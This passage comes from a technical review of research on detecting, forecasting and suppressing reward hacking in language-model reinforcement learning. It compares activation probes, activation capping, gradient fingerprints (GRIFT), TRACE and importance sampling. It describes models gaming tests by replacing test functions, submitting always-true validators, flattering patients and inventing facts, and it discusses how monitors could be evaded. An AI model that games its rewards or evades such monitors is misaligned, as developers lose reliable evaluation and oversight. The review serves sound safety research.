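Wilhelm and colleagues also asked the models to reason for about 64, 128, 256 or 512 tokens before answering, and averaged the score over each block of 64 tokens. Llama's score started high and then declined, while Qwen's rose towards the end. Falcon's score resembled Qwen's when 5% or 10% of Falcon's examples were hacks, and was more even when the share was higher. Each model's pattern held at every reasoning length.

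A monitor meant to interrupt a response would therefore have much more time to act with Llama than with Qwen. Even a late signal can come before the final answer, because the detector in these experiments reads only the reasoning. But it classifies each response using the average over the whole reasoning section, and Wilhelm and colleagues do not report how accurate it would be after only the first 64 tokens.

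Compared with answering directly, longer reasoning raised the average score for Llama and Falcon adapters with 5% or 10% hacks. For Qwen the change was smaller or negative. Control adapters stayed low, and adapters with 50% or 90% hacks already scored too high to rise much. Wilhelm and colleagues interpret this as reasoning amplifying the hacking computation, but note that the evidence is correlational. The classifier also scores the reasoning in one case and the answer in the other, so part of the difference may come from how it responds to each kind of text.

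In all these experiments, the models learned to hack from examples of hacks. An appendix names GRPO as the fine-tuning algorithm, but the paper describes no reward that the models could have learned to exploit. The results therefore concern detecting hacking before a response is finished, and don't show whether the method could give early warning that a training run is starting to go wrong.

### Capping an activation in realistic coding tasks

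Meek and colleagues studied hacks that a model chose by itself. Their data consists of 103 recorded attempts by Qwen3.5-27B, 42 of which ended in a hack. The attempts include tool calls, run for up to 120 turns and average about 80,000 tokens. Their detector is the difference-of-means direction between hacking and declining to hack, described in the previous section.

They chose layer 35 because the direction separated hacking passages from refusals best there, measured by AUROC on eight held-out attempts. They plot the AUROC without stating its value. The labels also limit how much the AUROC can show, because the language model that assigned them agreed with human annotators at an F1 of only 0.784. In a separate test, they predicted whether the model's next tool call would write a hack into the code. The highest projection over the last stretch of reasoning predicted this better than the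 average, which confirmed their suspicion that hacks follow short spikes in the projection.

A spike suggests an intervention that acts only on high values. With a direction v of length 1, an activation h has the projection p = v·h. Activation capping replaces h with

h − max(0, p − τ) × v,

so that the projection never exceeds the threshold τ. If τ is −4, a token with a projection of 3 moves down by 7 and a token at −6 stays where it is. Subtracting a constant 4 from every token, the usual kind of steering, would move them to −1 and −10.

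Meek and colleagues tested the cap twice on each of 30 tasks with corrupted tests, and also on the original versions of those tasks. An honest submission follows the specification even though it fails the corrupted tests.

| Intervention | Hack rate | Honest submissions | Original tasks solved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Cap at 0 | 10% | 67% | 75% |
| Cap at −4 | 5% | 78% | 77% |
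| Cap at −8 | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| Cap at −12 | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Cap at −16 | 0% | 85% | 73% |
| Written rules in the prompt | 2% | 78% | 77% |

The cap had no clear effect on capability, but 60 attempts are too few to rule out a moderate loss. The 90% confidence interval for the original 75% runs from 65% to 83%.

Written rules against hacking worked about as well as the activation cap. Meek and colleagues consider the rules fragile because one added sentence telling the model to disregard such rules undid most of their effect. They did not test that sentence on a model with capped activations, so it is still an assumption that capping is more robust.

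Capping may also work partly by making the model give up sooner. Meek and colleagues built another direction that tracks how close the model is to ending its reasoning and acting. Moving an activation away from hacking along their main direction also moves it slightly towards ending the reasoning (cosine similarity 0.24). They attribute this to the refusal passages, most of which come just before the model submits a failing solution.

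### From code to ordinary language

School of Reward Hacks also served as the test of transfer. Without intervention, Qwen hacked on 42% of 309 held-out prompts in ordinary language. Steering against the direction from the coding tasks lowered this to 28%, and the share of broken or meaningless answers fell from 4% to 1%. Meek and colleagues also optimised directions to make sentences that reject cheating more likely. These directions lowered the hack rate to as little as 6%, but 11% of the answers were then broken. The optimisation also used coding examples, but Meek and colleagues chose the target sentences for the new domain.

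The direction transferred from the coding tasks to ordinary language better than its scale did. On the coding tasks, subtracting between 2 and 8 cut the hack rate to 3% or less. In ordinary language, the researchers subtracted 24, a value they chose using 91 prompts set aside for tuning. They did not report a cap on this direction for ordinary language. An alarm threshold set on one part of a training run could likewise be wrong for another part with different tasks.

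The direction is also not specific to reward hacking. Meek and colleagues had the model write short stories in which a character faces an awkward question, with 120 stories at each steering strength. The character lied in about 33% of stories without steering, 56% with a steering strength of +16 along the hacking direction, and 27% with a strength of −16. A high projection onto this direction might therefore reflect deception in general, including deception the model is only writing about.

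None of these interventions took place during reinforcement learning. A cap applied then would change the rollouts that the update reinforces, and the policy could learn hacks that do not use the capped direction. Wu and Tang give this explanation for the hacking that remained when they removed the shortcut component during generation.

### Why a gradient might expose a shortcut

A response can contain convincing steps that had no influence on its answer. If a mathematics problem includes its answer disguised as a problem ID, the model can write a plausible derivation and then copy the ID. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, hypothesise that such responses produce different gradients. Their method, GRIFT, uses the gradient of the response's loss, −log p(response | prompt). The direction of this gradient depends on the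 parts of the network that made the response likely.

A simplified calculation shows how this could work. Suppose that the model gives the answer "6" a score of g₁a₁ + g₂a₂ and a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−score)). Here a₁ = v₁x₁ carries the answer from the hint and a₂ = v₂x₂ carries the answer from the model's own working. Attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, sets g₁ and g₂. Let every v and x equal 1. A response that copies the hint might have (g₁, g₂) = (3, 0), while one that relies on its working has (0, 3). Both give "6" a probability of 95.3%, and a₁ and a₂ are the same in both. But the gradient of the loss with respect to (v₁, v₂) is

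−(1 − 0.953) × (g₁x₁, g₂x₂),

or about (−0.14, 0) for the copied answer and (0, −0.14) for the solved one. The text and its probability are identical, yet the gradients are at right angles. Real networks have many overlapping routes, so whether the difference remains measurable is a matter for experiment.

### Building and labelling the fingerprints

The full gradient has one entry per weight, far too many to store for each response. GRIFT selects the five layers whose activations differ most from the previous layer's, adds small adapters to them, and computes the gradient for the adapters alone. It then uses a fixed random matrix to compress this gradient to 1,024 numbers and rescales the result to length 1 to produce the fingerprint.

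K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, then divides the fingerprints into two groups. An expert, played by GPT-5.3 in the experiments, reads the 16 responses nearest the centre of each group. The group with more honest responses becomes the honest cluster and the other becomes the hacking cluster. A new response gets the score

S = exp(−d⁻) / (exp(−d⁺) + exp(−d⁻)),

where d⁻ is its squared distance from the centre of the hacking cluster and d⁺ its squared distance from the centre of the honest one. With d⁻ at 0.4 and d⁺ at 1.2, S is 0.69 and the response looks more like a hack. (The paper's introduction describes a score that runs the other way, but the formula makes high values mean hacking.)

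This rule always produces a hacking cluster, even in a run without hacks, so GRIFT can sort responses once hacking exists but cannot by itself show that hacking has begun.

### Measuring reasoning effort instead

GRIFT has two baselines. CoT-Monitor follows Baker and colleagues in asking a language model to read the reasoning. TRACE, which Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, is based on the idea that a hack takes less effort than the task. It cuts off the written reasoning at several points, forces the model to answer at each one and measures the average reward. The score is the area under the resulting curve.

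Suppose a model answers after 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its reasoning. If it can get the answer from the hint without reasoning, its average rewards might be 0.8, 0.9, 1, 1 and 1, and the area under the reward curve would be 0.95. If it has to reason to reach the answer, the rewards might be 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, and the area would be about 0.33. TRACE flags a response when this area exceeds the average for the policy before reinforcement learning.

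TRACE doesn't need access to activations, but it requires many extra answers. With ten cut-off points and the five samples per point that Wang, Joshi and colleagues used for mathematics, scoring one response takes 50 short generations. In their experiments, the TRACE score rose sharply once a model began to hack and stayed flat in a run without hacking. Reasoning length and KL divergence changed similarly in both runs, which supports the earlier argument that KL is a weak sign of hacking.

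### Results on mathematics, code and logic

Wang, Pham and colleagues tested GRIFT at several checkpoints during reinforcement learning. The mathematics problems contained the answer disguised as an ID, and the programming problems had a solution in the prompt. The logic problems, taken from a law school admission test, had no planted flaw, but a model could earn the reward by guessing among the options. The table gives F1 scores, which are approximate where the researchers report only rounded values.

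| Task | GRIFT | TRACE | CoT-Monitor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mathematics, steps 5 to 15 | 0.67 to 0.77 | at most 0.53 | at most 0.43 |
| Code | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Logic | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The comparison with the baselines is more informative than the absolute F1 scores, because Wang, Pham and colleagues do not say whether F1 treats hacks as the positive class or averages over both classes. By step 30, 78.3% of the rewarded logic responses were hacks, and at that rate a detector that flagged every response would get an F1 of 0.88 for the hacking class.

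For mathematics and code, the researchers label responses with a counterfactual test: they replace the correct hint with a wrong one and count the response as a hack if the model then fails. This is a stronger standard than a reader's opinion, though it also counts a model as hacking if it can solve the problem but defers to the wrong hint. For logic, GPT-5 read the reasoning and judged whether it was sound. Because those labels came from reading the text, the logic result can't show that gradients reveal what text conceals. The CoT-Monitor baseline used Qwen2.5-72B, or the 32-billion-parameter version for code, and a stronger model might have closed part of the gap.

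TRACE's scores also depend on the setting. Wang, Joshi and colleagues reported an F1 near 1.0 in their own mathematics experiment, but they began measuring later than GRIFT's tests do, once the hacking model earned more reward than a clean one. They also warned that TRACE is poorly suited to multiple-choice questions, because a model can guess without reasoning.

On mathematics, GRIFT did best at step 5, when hacks were still a minority. At step 20, after the hack rate had reached 92%, its F1 fell to 0.16. K-means tends to produce groups of similar size, so it splits the data badly when nearly every response is of one kind. The same problem should arise while hacks are still very rare, but the experiments do not cover that case.

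Clustering the activations from the same layers gave 0.65, 0.66 and 0.61 at steps 5, 10 and 15, compared with GRIFT's 0.77, 0.76 and 0.67. Using gradients therefore improved the scores, though by less at step 15. A supervised classifier on those activations scored only 0.49, even though it had labels that the clustering lacked, so its poor result probably reflects how it was trained more than what the activations contain. Clustering text embeddings gave 0.50 to 0.58, and hacks were about as long as honest responses, which makes the completeness problem that Nagilla and colleagues found less likely here.

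GPT-5.3's labels were good enough to tell the clusters apart but not to estimate the hack rate. At step 75 of the programming run, GPT-5.3 labeled all 16 inspected responses in the honest cluster as honest, but the counterfactual test found that only 59% of the cluster was honest.

### Choosing training data with the score

GRIFT can also filter responses for further training. Wang, Pham and colleagues stopped reinforcement learning before hacking dominated, sampled new responses from that checkpoint and kept those with correct answers. They then fine-tuned the model on the subset that GRIFT rated as honest. For comparison, they also fine-tuned it on subsets selected with TRACE or at random. In the table, "only with hint" is the accuracy with the flaw present minus the share of problems the model solved genuinely.

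| Training | Maths: solved | Maths: only with hint | Code: solved | Code: only with hint | Logic: correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean environment | 48.4% | – | 36.5% | – | – |
| No intervention | 5.7% | 62.2% | 16.2% | 65.7% | 44.3% |
| Starting checkpoint | 30.5% | 11.5% | 19.6% | 29.9% | 45.6% |
| Random selection | 32.0% | 13.8% | 15.9% | 38.7% | 48.3% |
| TRACE selection | 35.0% | 12.1% | 15.4% | 51.8% | 50.4% |
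| GRIFT selection | 37.1% | 8.6% | 23.3% | 9.5% | 53.5% |

The programming result is the clearest. GRIFT's selection cut hint-dependent answers by two thirds from the starting checkpoint, while the other selections increased them. GRIFT's lead over TRACE is about 9 of 440 test problems in mathematics and about 7 of 230 in logic, so either lead could be due to chance. GRIFT did select cleaner data for mathematics, where 88% of its chosen responses passed the counterfactual test, compared with 71% for TRACE.

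Selecting responses by hacking score acts as a mild penalty, because training favours responses with low scores. Wang, Pham and colleagues selected data once. Repeating the selection in every round would favour hacks whose gradients resemble those of honest work, but they did not test for this. Wang, Joshi and colleagues similarly expect that a model penalised using TRACE would learn to hack only once its full reasoning is in place.

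### The cost of the extra backward pass

By a common rule of thumb, a forward pass takes about 2N arithmetic operations per token, where N is the number of weights, and a full backward pass takes about 4N. Half of the backward pass computes gradients for the weights, and the other half carries the error signal back through the layers. GRIFT freezes the original weights, so it needs little more than the second half. Scoring a finished response takes up to 4N operations per token, 2N forward and 2N back.

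A GRPO step with a KL penalty takes about 10N FLOPs per token: 2N to sample the response, 2N to run the reference model and 6N for the update. GRIFT would increase this by at most 40%. Running time should increase by less, because sampling produces one token at a time while GRIFT's extra pass processes all the tokens together.

Wang, Pham and colleagues report times per sample of 2.82 minutes with five selected layers, 10.2 minutes with adapters in every layer and 120 minutes for the full gradient. These times are implausibly long for a model with 4 billion parameters. If 2.82 minutes were instead the total for the 730 logic responses in the test set, each response would take about 0.23 seconds, which is closer to what the operation count suggests.

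A developer might avoid most of this computation by reusing the training gradient. If the policy has not changed since it sampled a rollout, GRPO's gradient for that rollout, without the KL term, is a multiple of the gradient GRIFT uses. Training normally sums the gradients over a batch, so the developer would first have to record each rollout's contribution at the selected layers. A rollout with an advantage of zero would still need a separate pass. The GRIFT experiments did not include this approach.

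### Running the detectors throughout training

The three methods place their costs in different parts of the process.

| Detector | Labels | Refitting | Extra compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilhelm and colleagues | Responses from one hacking and one honest adapter | SAEs and classifiers, if activations drift | About 2% of a forward pass |
| Meek and colleagues | Judged passages from attempts that ended in a hack | Threshold for each kind of task, perhaps the direction | One dot product per token |
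| GRIFT | 32 inspected responses per checkpoint | New clusters at each checkpoint | Up to 40% more operations |

The 2% figure is for an 8-billion-parameter model with activations of 4,096 entries, and it excludes training the SAEs. For Meek and colleagues, producing labels takes the most resources. An average attempt took about three hours on an H200, a high-end GPU, and a language model judged more than 100,000 passages from the 42 attempts that ended in hacks. A developer would also need examples of hacks before the policy had produced any, so the examples would have to come from another model or an earlier run.

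It is unknown how often the sparse features would need refitting. The detector works on new mixtures, so it tolerates a change of adapter when the data come from the same two sources, but reinforcement learning on new tasks could move activations further. Tracking the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² is a partial check, since a rise would show that the dictionary no longer fits. Nagilla and colleagues leave tracking features across checkpoints to future work, and so does *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), which proposes monitoring a reward model's unstable features while the policy trains.

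GRIFT avoids an outdated baseline by clustering again at each checkpoint, but its scores then have no common scale. Scores of 0.7 at step 5 and step 15 are measured against different cluster centres, so a developer cannot plot the average score as a trend. Keeping the centres from an early checkpoint would restore the scale, but the developer would have to assume that gradients from honest responses stay in the same place while the policy learns.

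## Estimating the probability of a hack before it is sampled

The detectors in the previous section score existing responses. It is harder to forecast a hack while it is still too rare to appear in the rollouts. If a policy hacks once in 100,000 responses and each training step uses 256 rollouts, as in Wu and Tang's experiments, a developer should expect to wait about 390 steps for one example.

### Abrupt changes in small agents

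Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents in four simulated settings: road traffic, the public response to COVID, insulin dosing for diabetes and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards and measured the true reward separately. With five of these proxies, larger networks earned less true reward than smaller ones. With four of those five, the true reward dropped sharply at a particular network size. Pan and colleagues call these drops phase transitions.

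In one traffic task, cars join a highway from a ramp. The true reward favours short journeys, but the proxy measures average speed. Smaller networks let the car they controlled merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped it on the ramp, where it never finished its journey. This kept the average speed high because the highway cars, which were more numerous, didn't have to slow down. Nothing in the smaller networks' behaviour suggested that larger networks would stop the car.

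These transitions appeared between separately trained networks of different sizes. Pan and colleagues varied training time only in Riverraid, where the true reward rose with the proxy reward at first and later fell. Their results are therefore weak evidence about how suddenly a hack appears within a single training run.

They also proposed a benchmark called Polynomaly, in which a detector receives a trusted policy and has to decide whether another policy is acceptable or problematic. Their baseline detectors compare the probabilities P and Q that the two policies assign to actions in the same situations. One measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

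½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = (P + Q)/2,

and another is the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities. A detector then takes either the mean or the range of these distances over a rollout. The table gives AUROC.

| Task and flaw in the proxy | Acceptable / problematic policies | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
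| Merging, wrong weights | 3 / 7 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Merging, speed measured only near the ramp | 7 / 9 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Merging, speed instead of journey time | 16 / 7 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 3 / 9 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| COVID, political cost ignored | 7 / 6 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

No detector worked on every task. The AUROC figures are also coarse, because three acceptable and seven problematic policies make only 21 pairs, and ranking one more pair correctly raises the AUROC by about 0.05. Like KL divergence, these distances measure how different a policy is, not whether the difference is harmful. Polynomaly tests whether a detector recognises a policy that has already gone wrong, which is easier than forecasting that one will.

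### Why the hack rate gives little warning

Extrapolation continues a curve through past measurements, so it fails when the measurements have not yet changed. Suppose a hack starts at one response in 100,000 and its odds double every 10 steps. Its rate is 0.06% at step 60, 1% at step 100, 8% at step 130 and 57% at step 170. A developer who reads 64 rollouts at each checkpoint will probably see no hacks until about step 100, and extrapolating from those checkpoints would predict that the rate stays at zero.

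The log-odds, however, rise by 0.69 every 10 steps from the start. A developer who could measure the probability while it was tiny could therefore fit a straight line to the log-odds and forecast when the probability would rise sharply.

Real training may be less regular. Reinforcement learning directly reinforces only what the policy samples, so until the policy samples a hack, the hack's probability can change only as a side effect of other updates. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) shows that a behavior can become common even if the policy rarely samples it at first. The company secretly rewarded Llama-3.2-1B for using a particular word in stories about an ancient forest. "Midnight" appeared in 1.56% of stories at first and reached 50% after 18 steps. "Copper" started at 0.31% and reached 50% after 45 steps. "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and was at 47.7%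 when the run ended after 100 steps.

Prime Intellect concludes that no hack is rare enough to be safe, but its experiment does not cover hacks that a run never samples. Each step used 128 responses, so the policy would have produced "Tuesday" about once every five steps from the beginning.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates a small probability by drawing samples from a different distribution, in which the event is common, and correcting for the difference. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, apply it to rare inputs that trigger a given output. For a hack, the same identity is

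P(hack) = average, over y drawn from q, of hack(y) × p(y)/q(y).

p(y) is the probability of text y under the policy, q(y) is its probability under a helper model, and hack(y) is 1 if y is a hack and 0 otherwise. Each sample y has weight p(y)/q(y).

A hack with a probability of 0.00001 appears an average of 0.01 times in 1,000 ordinary samples, so a direct count will almost always be zero. Suppose a helper produces the hack half the time, and the samples containing it have an average weight of 0.00002. About 500 of the helper's 1,000 samples will then contain the hack, and the estimate is 500 × 0.00002/1,000 = 0.00001.

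The formula is correct on average, but a single estimate can be far off. For example, suppose the policy can reach the same hack by two routes. It takes route A with probability 0.000001 and route B with probability 0.0001, so the true hack probability is 0.000101. The helper takes route A half the time but route B only once in 100,000 samples. In 99% of experiments with 1,000 samples, route B never appears and the estimate is about 0.000001, a hundred times too low. In the other 1%, a single route B sample with a weight of 10 raises the estimate to 0.01, a hundred times too high. When the average depends on a few rare, heavily weighted samples, most estimates are therefore too low.

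### Reasoning interpolation

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, used importance sampling to look for early indicators of reward hacking in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20b. The tasks come from djinn, a collection of programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Each problem has a weak checker and a secure one, and a hack passes only the weak one. For example, one weak checker accepts a validation function from the submission, so the exploit is to supply a function that always returns True. The prompt includes a hint detailed enough to carry out the exploit.

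The helper has to produce hacks by routes that the policy might plausibly take. EleutherAI's solution, reasoning interpolation, works as follows:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on problems followed directly by exploits, with no reasoning in between. This copy is the donor.
2. Let the donor reason before it answers. It still produced exploits in about 34% of cases, and its reasoning generally stated the intention.
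3. Give the opening words of that reasoning to the original model as if it had written them, and let it continue.

Because fine-tuning never touched the donor's reasoning directly, that reasoning should still resemble the original model's. The original model writes everything after the prefix, so only the prefix needs a weight. For one problem, the estimate is

(1/m) × Σ hack(i) × p(y_i)/q(y_i),

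where y_i is the i-th of m prefixes, and EleutherAI averages this over all problems with the same kind of exploit.

At the first checkpoint, five-word prefixes from the donor had an average log-probability of −15.8 under the original model, a probability of about one in 7 million, and led to an exploit 4.1% of the time. Prefixes from a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B led to exploits 3.8% of the time but had a log-probability of −44.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote prefixes with a log-probability of −28.8 that led to exploits only 0.5% of the time. Lengthening the donor's prefixes to 100 words raised the exploit rate to 18.6% but lowered the log-probability to −145.9, so the weights became more extreme.

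The model under study, GPT-OSS-20b, learned to hack through fine-tuning on examples of exploits, not through reinforcement learning. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an earlier attempt in which Qwen models learned to hack very slowly, after which the group switched to fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raises a hack's probability even if the model never samples one, whereas reinforcement learning requires the model to sample the hack first. This difference matters most for rare hacks.

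### Estimated and measured rates

EleutherAI compared its estimates with the rates it measured by ordinary sampling, with 64 attempts per problem at the first five checkpoints and three per problem at the rest.

| Training step | Estimated rate | Measured rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
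| 76 | 140% | 35% |
| 100 | 110% | 44% |
| 228 | 110% | 61% |

EleutherAI reports that the early estimates were too low by two to five orders of magnitude. At steps 6 and 25, its published ratios are a tenth of what its own rates imply, so either the ratios or the rates contain an error. The late estimates exceed 100%, so they are also based on noisy weights. Ordinary sampling found two exploits in about 10,000 attempts at step 1, long before importance sampling gave a usable estimate.

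The early estimates were low mainly because the donor's prefixes made the exploit explicit from the start, whereas most real exploits early in training seemed to be accidents, in which harmless reasoning happened to end in exploitative code. EleutherAI searched the reasoning behind real exploits for words such as "cheat" and "bypass" and found none in 62.5% of exploits at step 15, compared with 16.7% at step 44. A word search can miss intentions expressed in other terms, but the pattern resembles the early phase in Wu and Tang's runs, when models rewrote tests without gaining from it.

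Four of the more complicated kinds of exploit first appeared in ordinary samples at step 25. The estimate for them at that step was 0.081%, close to the measured 0.099%. But the measured rate is based on only about four hacks, from 64 attempts at each of 62 problems. Before step 25, there were no sampled hacks of these kinds to check the estimates against.

### Predicting from the trend

An estimate that is always too low by the same factor still has the right slope on a logarithmic scale. If the true rate rises from 0.001% to 0.01% and the estimate rises from 0.0000001% to 0.000001%, both have grown tenfold. EleutherAI therefore fitted a line to the estimates from the first two or three checkpoints and used its slope to predict whether the model would eventually use a given exploit in more than 10% of its responses.

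The 16 cases covered eight kinds of exploit, each tested in a model fine-tuned on exploits and in a control model fine-tuned on ordinary data. Six cases crossed the threshold, all in the exploit-trained model. Reasoning interpolation ranked the cases with an AUROC of 0.90 from two checkpoints and 1.00 from three. The corresponding AUROCs were 0.63 and 0.82 for prefixes from the Qwen donor, 0.27 and 0.52 for prefixes from Claude, and 0.50 and 0.45 for the log-probability of example exploits.

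EleutherAI acknowledges that the task was easy. A score that only distinguished the exploit-trained model from the control, and ordered the eight kinds at random, would rank all 48 pairs involving the control model correctly and, on average, half of the other 12, for an AUROC of 54/60, or 0.90. The perfect score from three checkpoints also required ranking the exploit-trained model's two negative cases below its six positive ones, which a random ordering does once in 28 tries.

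The slope is also less stable than the AUROC suggests. Between steps 6 and 15, the overall estimate fell by a factor of 1,000 while the measured hack rate rose by 50%. EleutherAI does not report how well the slope of the measured rate would have predicted the outcome, so importance sampling may have been no better than simply counting hacks.

EleutherAI's post describes the training and test exploits as separate, but it also says that training used the 611 test problems, and the reported step and epoch counts are consistent with 611 problems. If the model trained on the test exploits, the result is even weaker evidence about unfamiliar hacks. Either way, a developer needs examples of an exploit to train the donor, so the method cannot estimate the probability of a hack that nobody has thought of.

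### Estimating without finding an example

Wu and Hilton also tested a method that uses activations to estimate the probability of the rare output without finding an example of it. The method splits each final activation into two uncorrelated parts, a and b, and combines every a with every b. Suppose the parts contribute (1, 6), (2, 1) and (5, 2) to a score on three inputs, and the model produces the rare output when the total reaches 10. None of the three inputs reaches 10, but one of the nine combinations does (5 + 6 = 11), so the estimate is one in nine. With 65,536 real activations, the method considers about 4.3 billion combinations.

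The estimate is reliable only if the parts are independent, and parts can be uncorrelated without being independent. In tests on small transformers with one to four layers, Wu and Hilton found this method better than ordinary sampling but generally worse than importance sampling. The rare event in these tests was a single token chosen in advance. A programming hack extends over many tokens, so no single activation determines it.

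*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes another approach, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If each of five stages has a probability of 0.1 given the previous one, the whole chain has a probability of 0.00001, but a developer can estimate each stage's probability from a modest number of samples. This requires a score that measures partial progress towards the event, which may be hard to define for an exploit that either works or fails.

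### Measured lead times

A more direct test is to record when a signal rises and when hacking follows. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) did this in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, which they trained with GRPO on programming problems whose tests had three known flaws. At each checkpoint they showed the model a fixed set of hacked solutions and asked whether each one solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and how it exploited them. Two other language models graded the answers from 0 to 5. The signal is the share of solutions for which all three grades were at least 4.

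This share passed 0.35 at about step 124. The hack rate reached 25% and stayed there from about step 164, so the signal preceded widespread hacking by about 40 steps. Individual hacks appeared earlier. In one of the paper's examples, the model already submits an object that compares as equal to any expected answer at step 40. A developer who read enough rollouts could have found hacks well before the signal crossed its threshold.

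Better evidence comes from comparing checkpoints with similar hack rates. Among checkpoints with a current rate below 5%, the average rate 20 steps later was 5% when the signal was low, 18% when intermediate and 37% when high. The signal therefore seems to add information beyond the current rate, although part of the difference could arise if the high-signal checkpoints already had hack rates of, say, 4% and the low-signal ones 0.5%.

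Beigi and colleagues also built concept directions from activations recorded just before the model answered. The signal for correctness rose at step 22, the one for test acceptance at step 43, and the one for exploits at step 96, each a few steps before the corresponding grade rose. But they built the directions from the model at step 200, when hacking was already common. A developer at step 96 would not yet have that model and would have to take the directions from an earlier training run.

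An alarm based on the graded answers could also keep sounding after the hacking had mostly stopped. When the researchers switched to a correct reward at step 180, the hack rate fell from 40% to 3%, but the signal stayed near 0.73. When they restored the flawed tests, the rate rose to 25% within 22 steps. The signal appears to track the model's ability to hack more than its current hacking.

Lead times also depend on the definition of onset. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more reproducible definition that uses both the gap between the proxy and a clean reward and the frequency of the shortcut in high-scoring outputs. The procedure finds the earliest step at which both measures pass their thresholds, repeats this for 12 pairs of thresholds and takes the most common step.

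### Forecasting from earlier runs

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) forecasts when hacking will start before a training run begins, without using internal signals. Its simulator stores the probabilities of a correct response, a hack and any other response for each training prompt. It draws simulated rollouts and updates the probabilities using rules fitted to earlier runs, including how reinforcing a hack on one prompt spreads it to others.

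A simulator fitted to 10 runs of Qwen3-0.6B was used to predict the onset of hacking, when half of the rollouts are hacks, in eight training set-ups for Qwen3-4B. On average, its predicted median onset for a set-up differed from the observed median by 11.3%. Using five real runs of a set-up to predict five others gave an error of 23.5%, probably because the onset varies so much between repeated runs.

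Deng and colleagues also found that a policy with a higher initial hack rate sometimes took longer to reach the onset. Even a perfect probability estimate could not fully predict the timing, which also depends on the learning rate, the order of the prompts and the number of rollouts. In Prime Intellect's forest stories, rarer words generally took longer to spread, but only the rewarded word changed between those runs. When the company varied the difficulty of the visible task instead, the time for a hidden word to reach 50% ranged from 38 to 77 steps.

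The simulator depends on earlier runs in the same environment and on a detector that recognises the hack. If a hack never appears in the initial rollouts, the researchers choose a small positive starting probability for it. If that value is wrong by several orders of magnitude, the predicted onset could shift considerably. An importance-sampling estimate could replace the chosen value, though Deng and colleagues did not try this.

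## Activation probes as a penalty in three training environments

Advantage Modification uses the shortcut direction as a penalty, but Wu and Tang did not check whether the direction still detected hacks after training against it. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) measured this for activation probes in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, using three environments and 670 training runs. The first version of the work, a December 2025 post titled *Steering RL Training*, had one main environment and three runs per method. An intermediate version, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, added a second environment.

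### The environments and their flaws

The coding environment closely resembles Wu and Tang's. It has the same rewards (0.5 for code that compiles and another 3 for passing the tests) and the same flaw, a run_tests() function that the policy can replace. A response counts as a hack if it passes its own tests but fails the real ones.

In the medical chat environment, the model answers patients' questions from an online forum. Each ends with a leading question that suggests a correct diagnosis half the time and an incorrect one otherwise. In one incorrect example, the patient asks whether smoking strengthens the gums. An answer that agrees with a physician's reference answer earns a reward of 1. A wrong answer earns 0.5 if it agrees with the patient, so the hack is sycophancy.

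Wong and colleagues call sycophancy a suboptimal strategy here, because a correct answer always earns more. But a policy that always agreed with the patient would average 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. A policy that ignored the leading questions would have to be right roughly three quarters of the time to match that, and the untrained model was right on about 25% of the training questions.

The third task is to write a one-paragraph biography of a famous person. Language models extract the checkable claims and compare them with the start of the person's Wikipedia article. The correctness score is the share of claims that the article supports. The detail score is the number of claims divided by 15, capped at 1. A third score measures writing quality, and very simple prose incurs a deduction. The scoring is flawed because detail counts double, so the policy can gain by inventing facts. A biography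 counts as a hack if its detail score is above 0.70 and its correctness score is below 0.20.

### Training and monitoring

Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and switched off its written reasoning. Each step used 256 rollouts, 16 for each of 16 prompts. Training lasted 400 steps, or 200 for biographies. They ran every experiment with ten random seeds, which mainly changed the order of the training data.

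They trained the probes on data unrelated to the environments. The coding probe was trained on examples of deception, the medical probe on sycophantic replies and the biography probe on hallucinated facts. A deception probe was a questionable choice for code, given that Wu and Tang found a deception direction separated hacks from other rollouts much less well than a shortcut direction.

Each probe reads one layer's activations across the whole response and outputs a score between 0 and 1. The researchers set the threshold so that the probe flagged 5% of the honest examples in its own validation data. In the coding environment, a flagged rollout lost 3 points, the same number that a correct solution earned. The probes read the activations of the policy as it trained. Many earlier studies instead ran their probes on a frozen copy of the model, so changes in the network could not cause errors.

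For comparison, the language model Qwen3 235B served as a monitor. It read each response and rated it from 0 to 10. Its prompt explained how the evaluation worked but did not mention the flaw.

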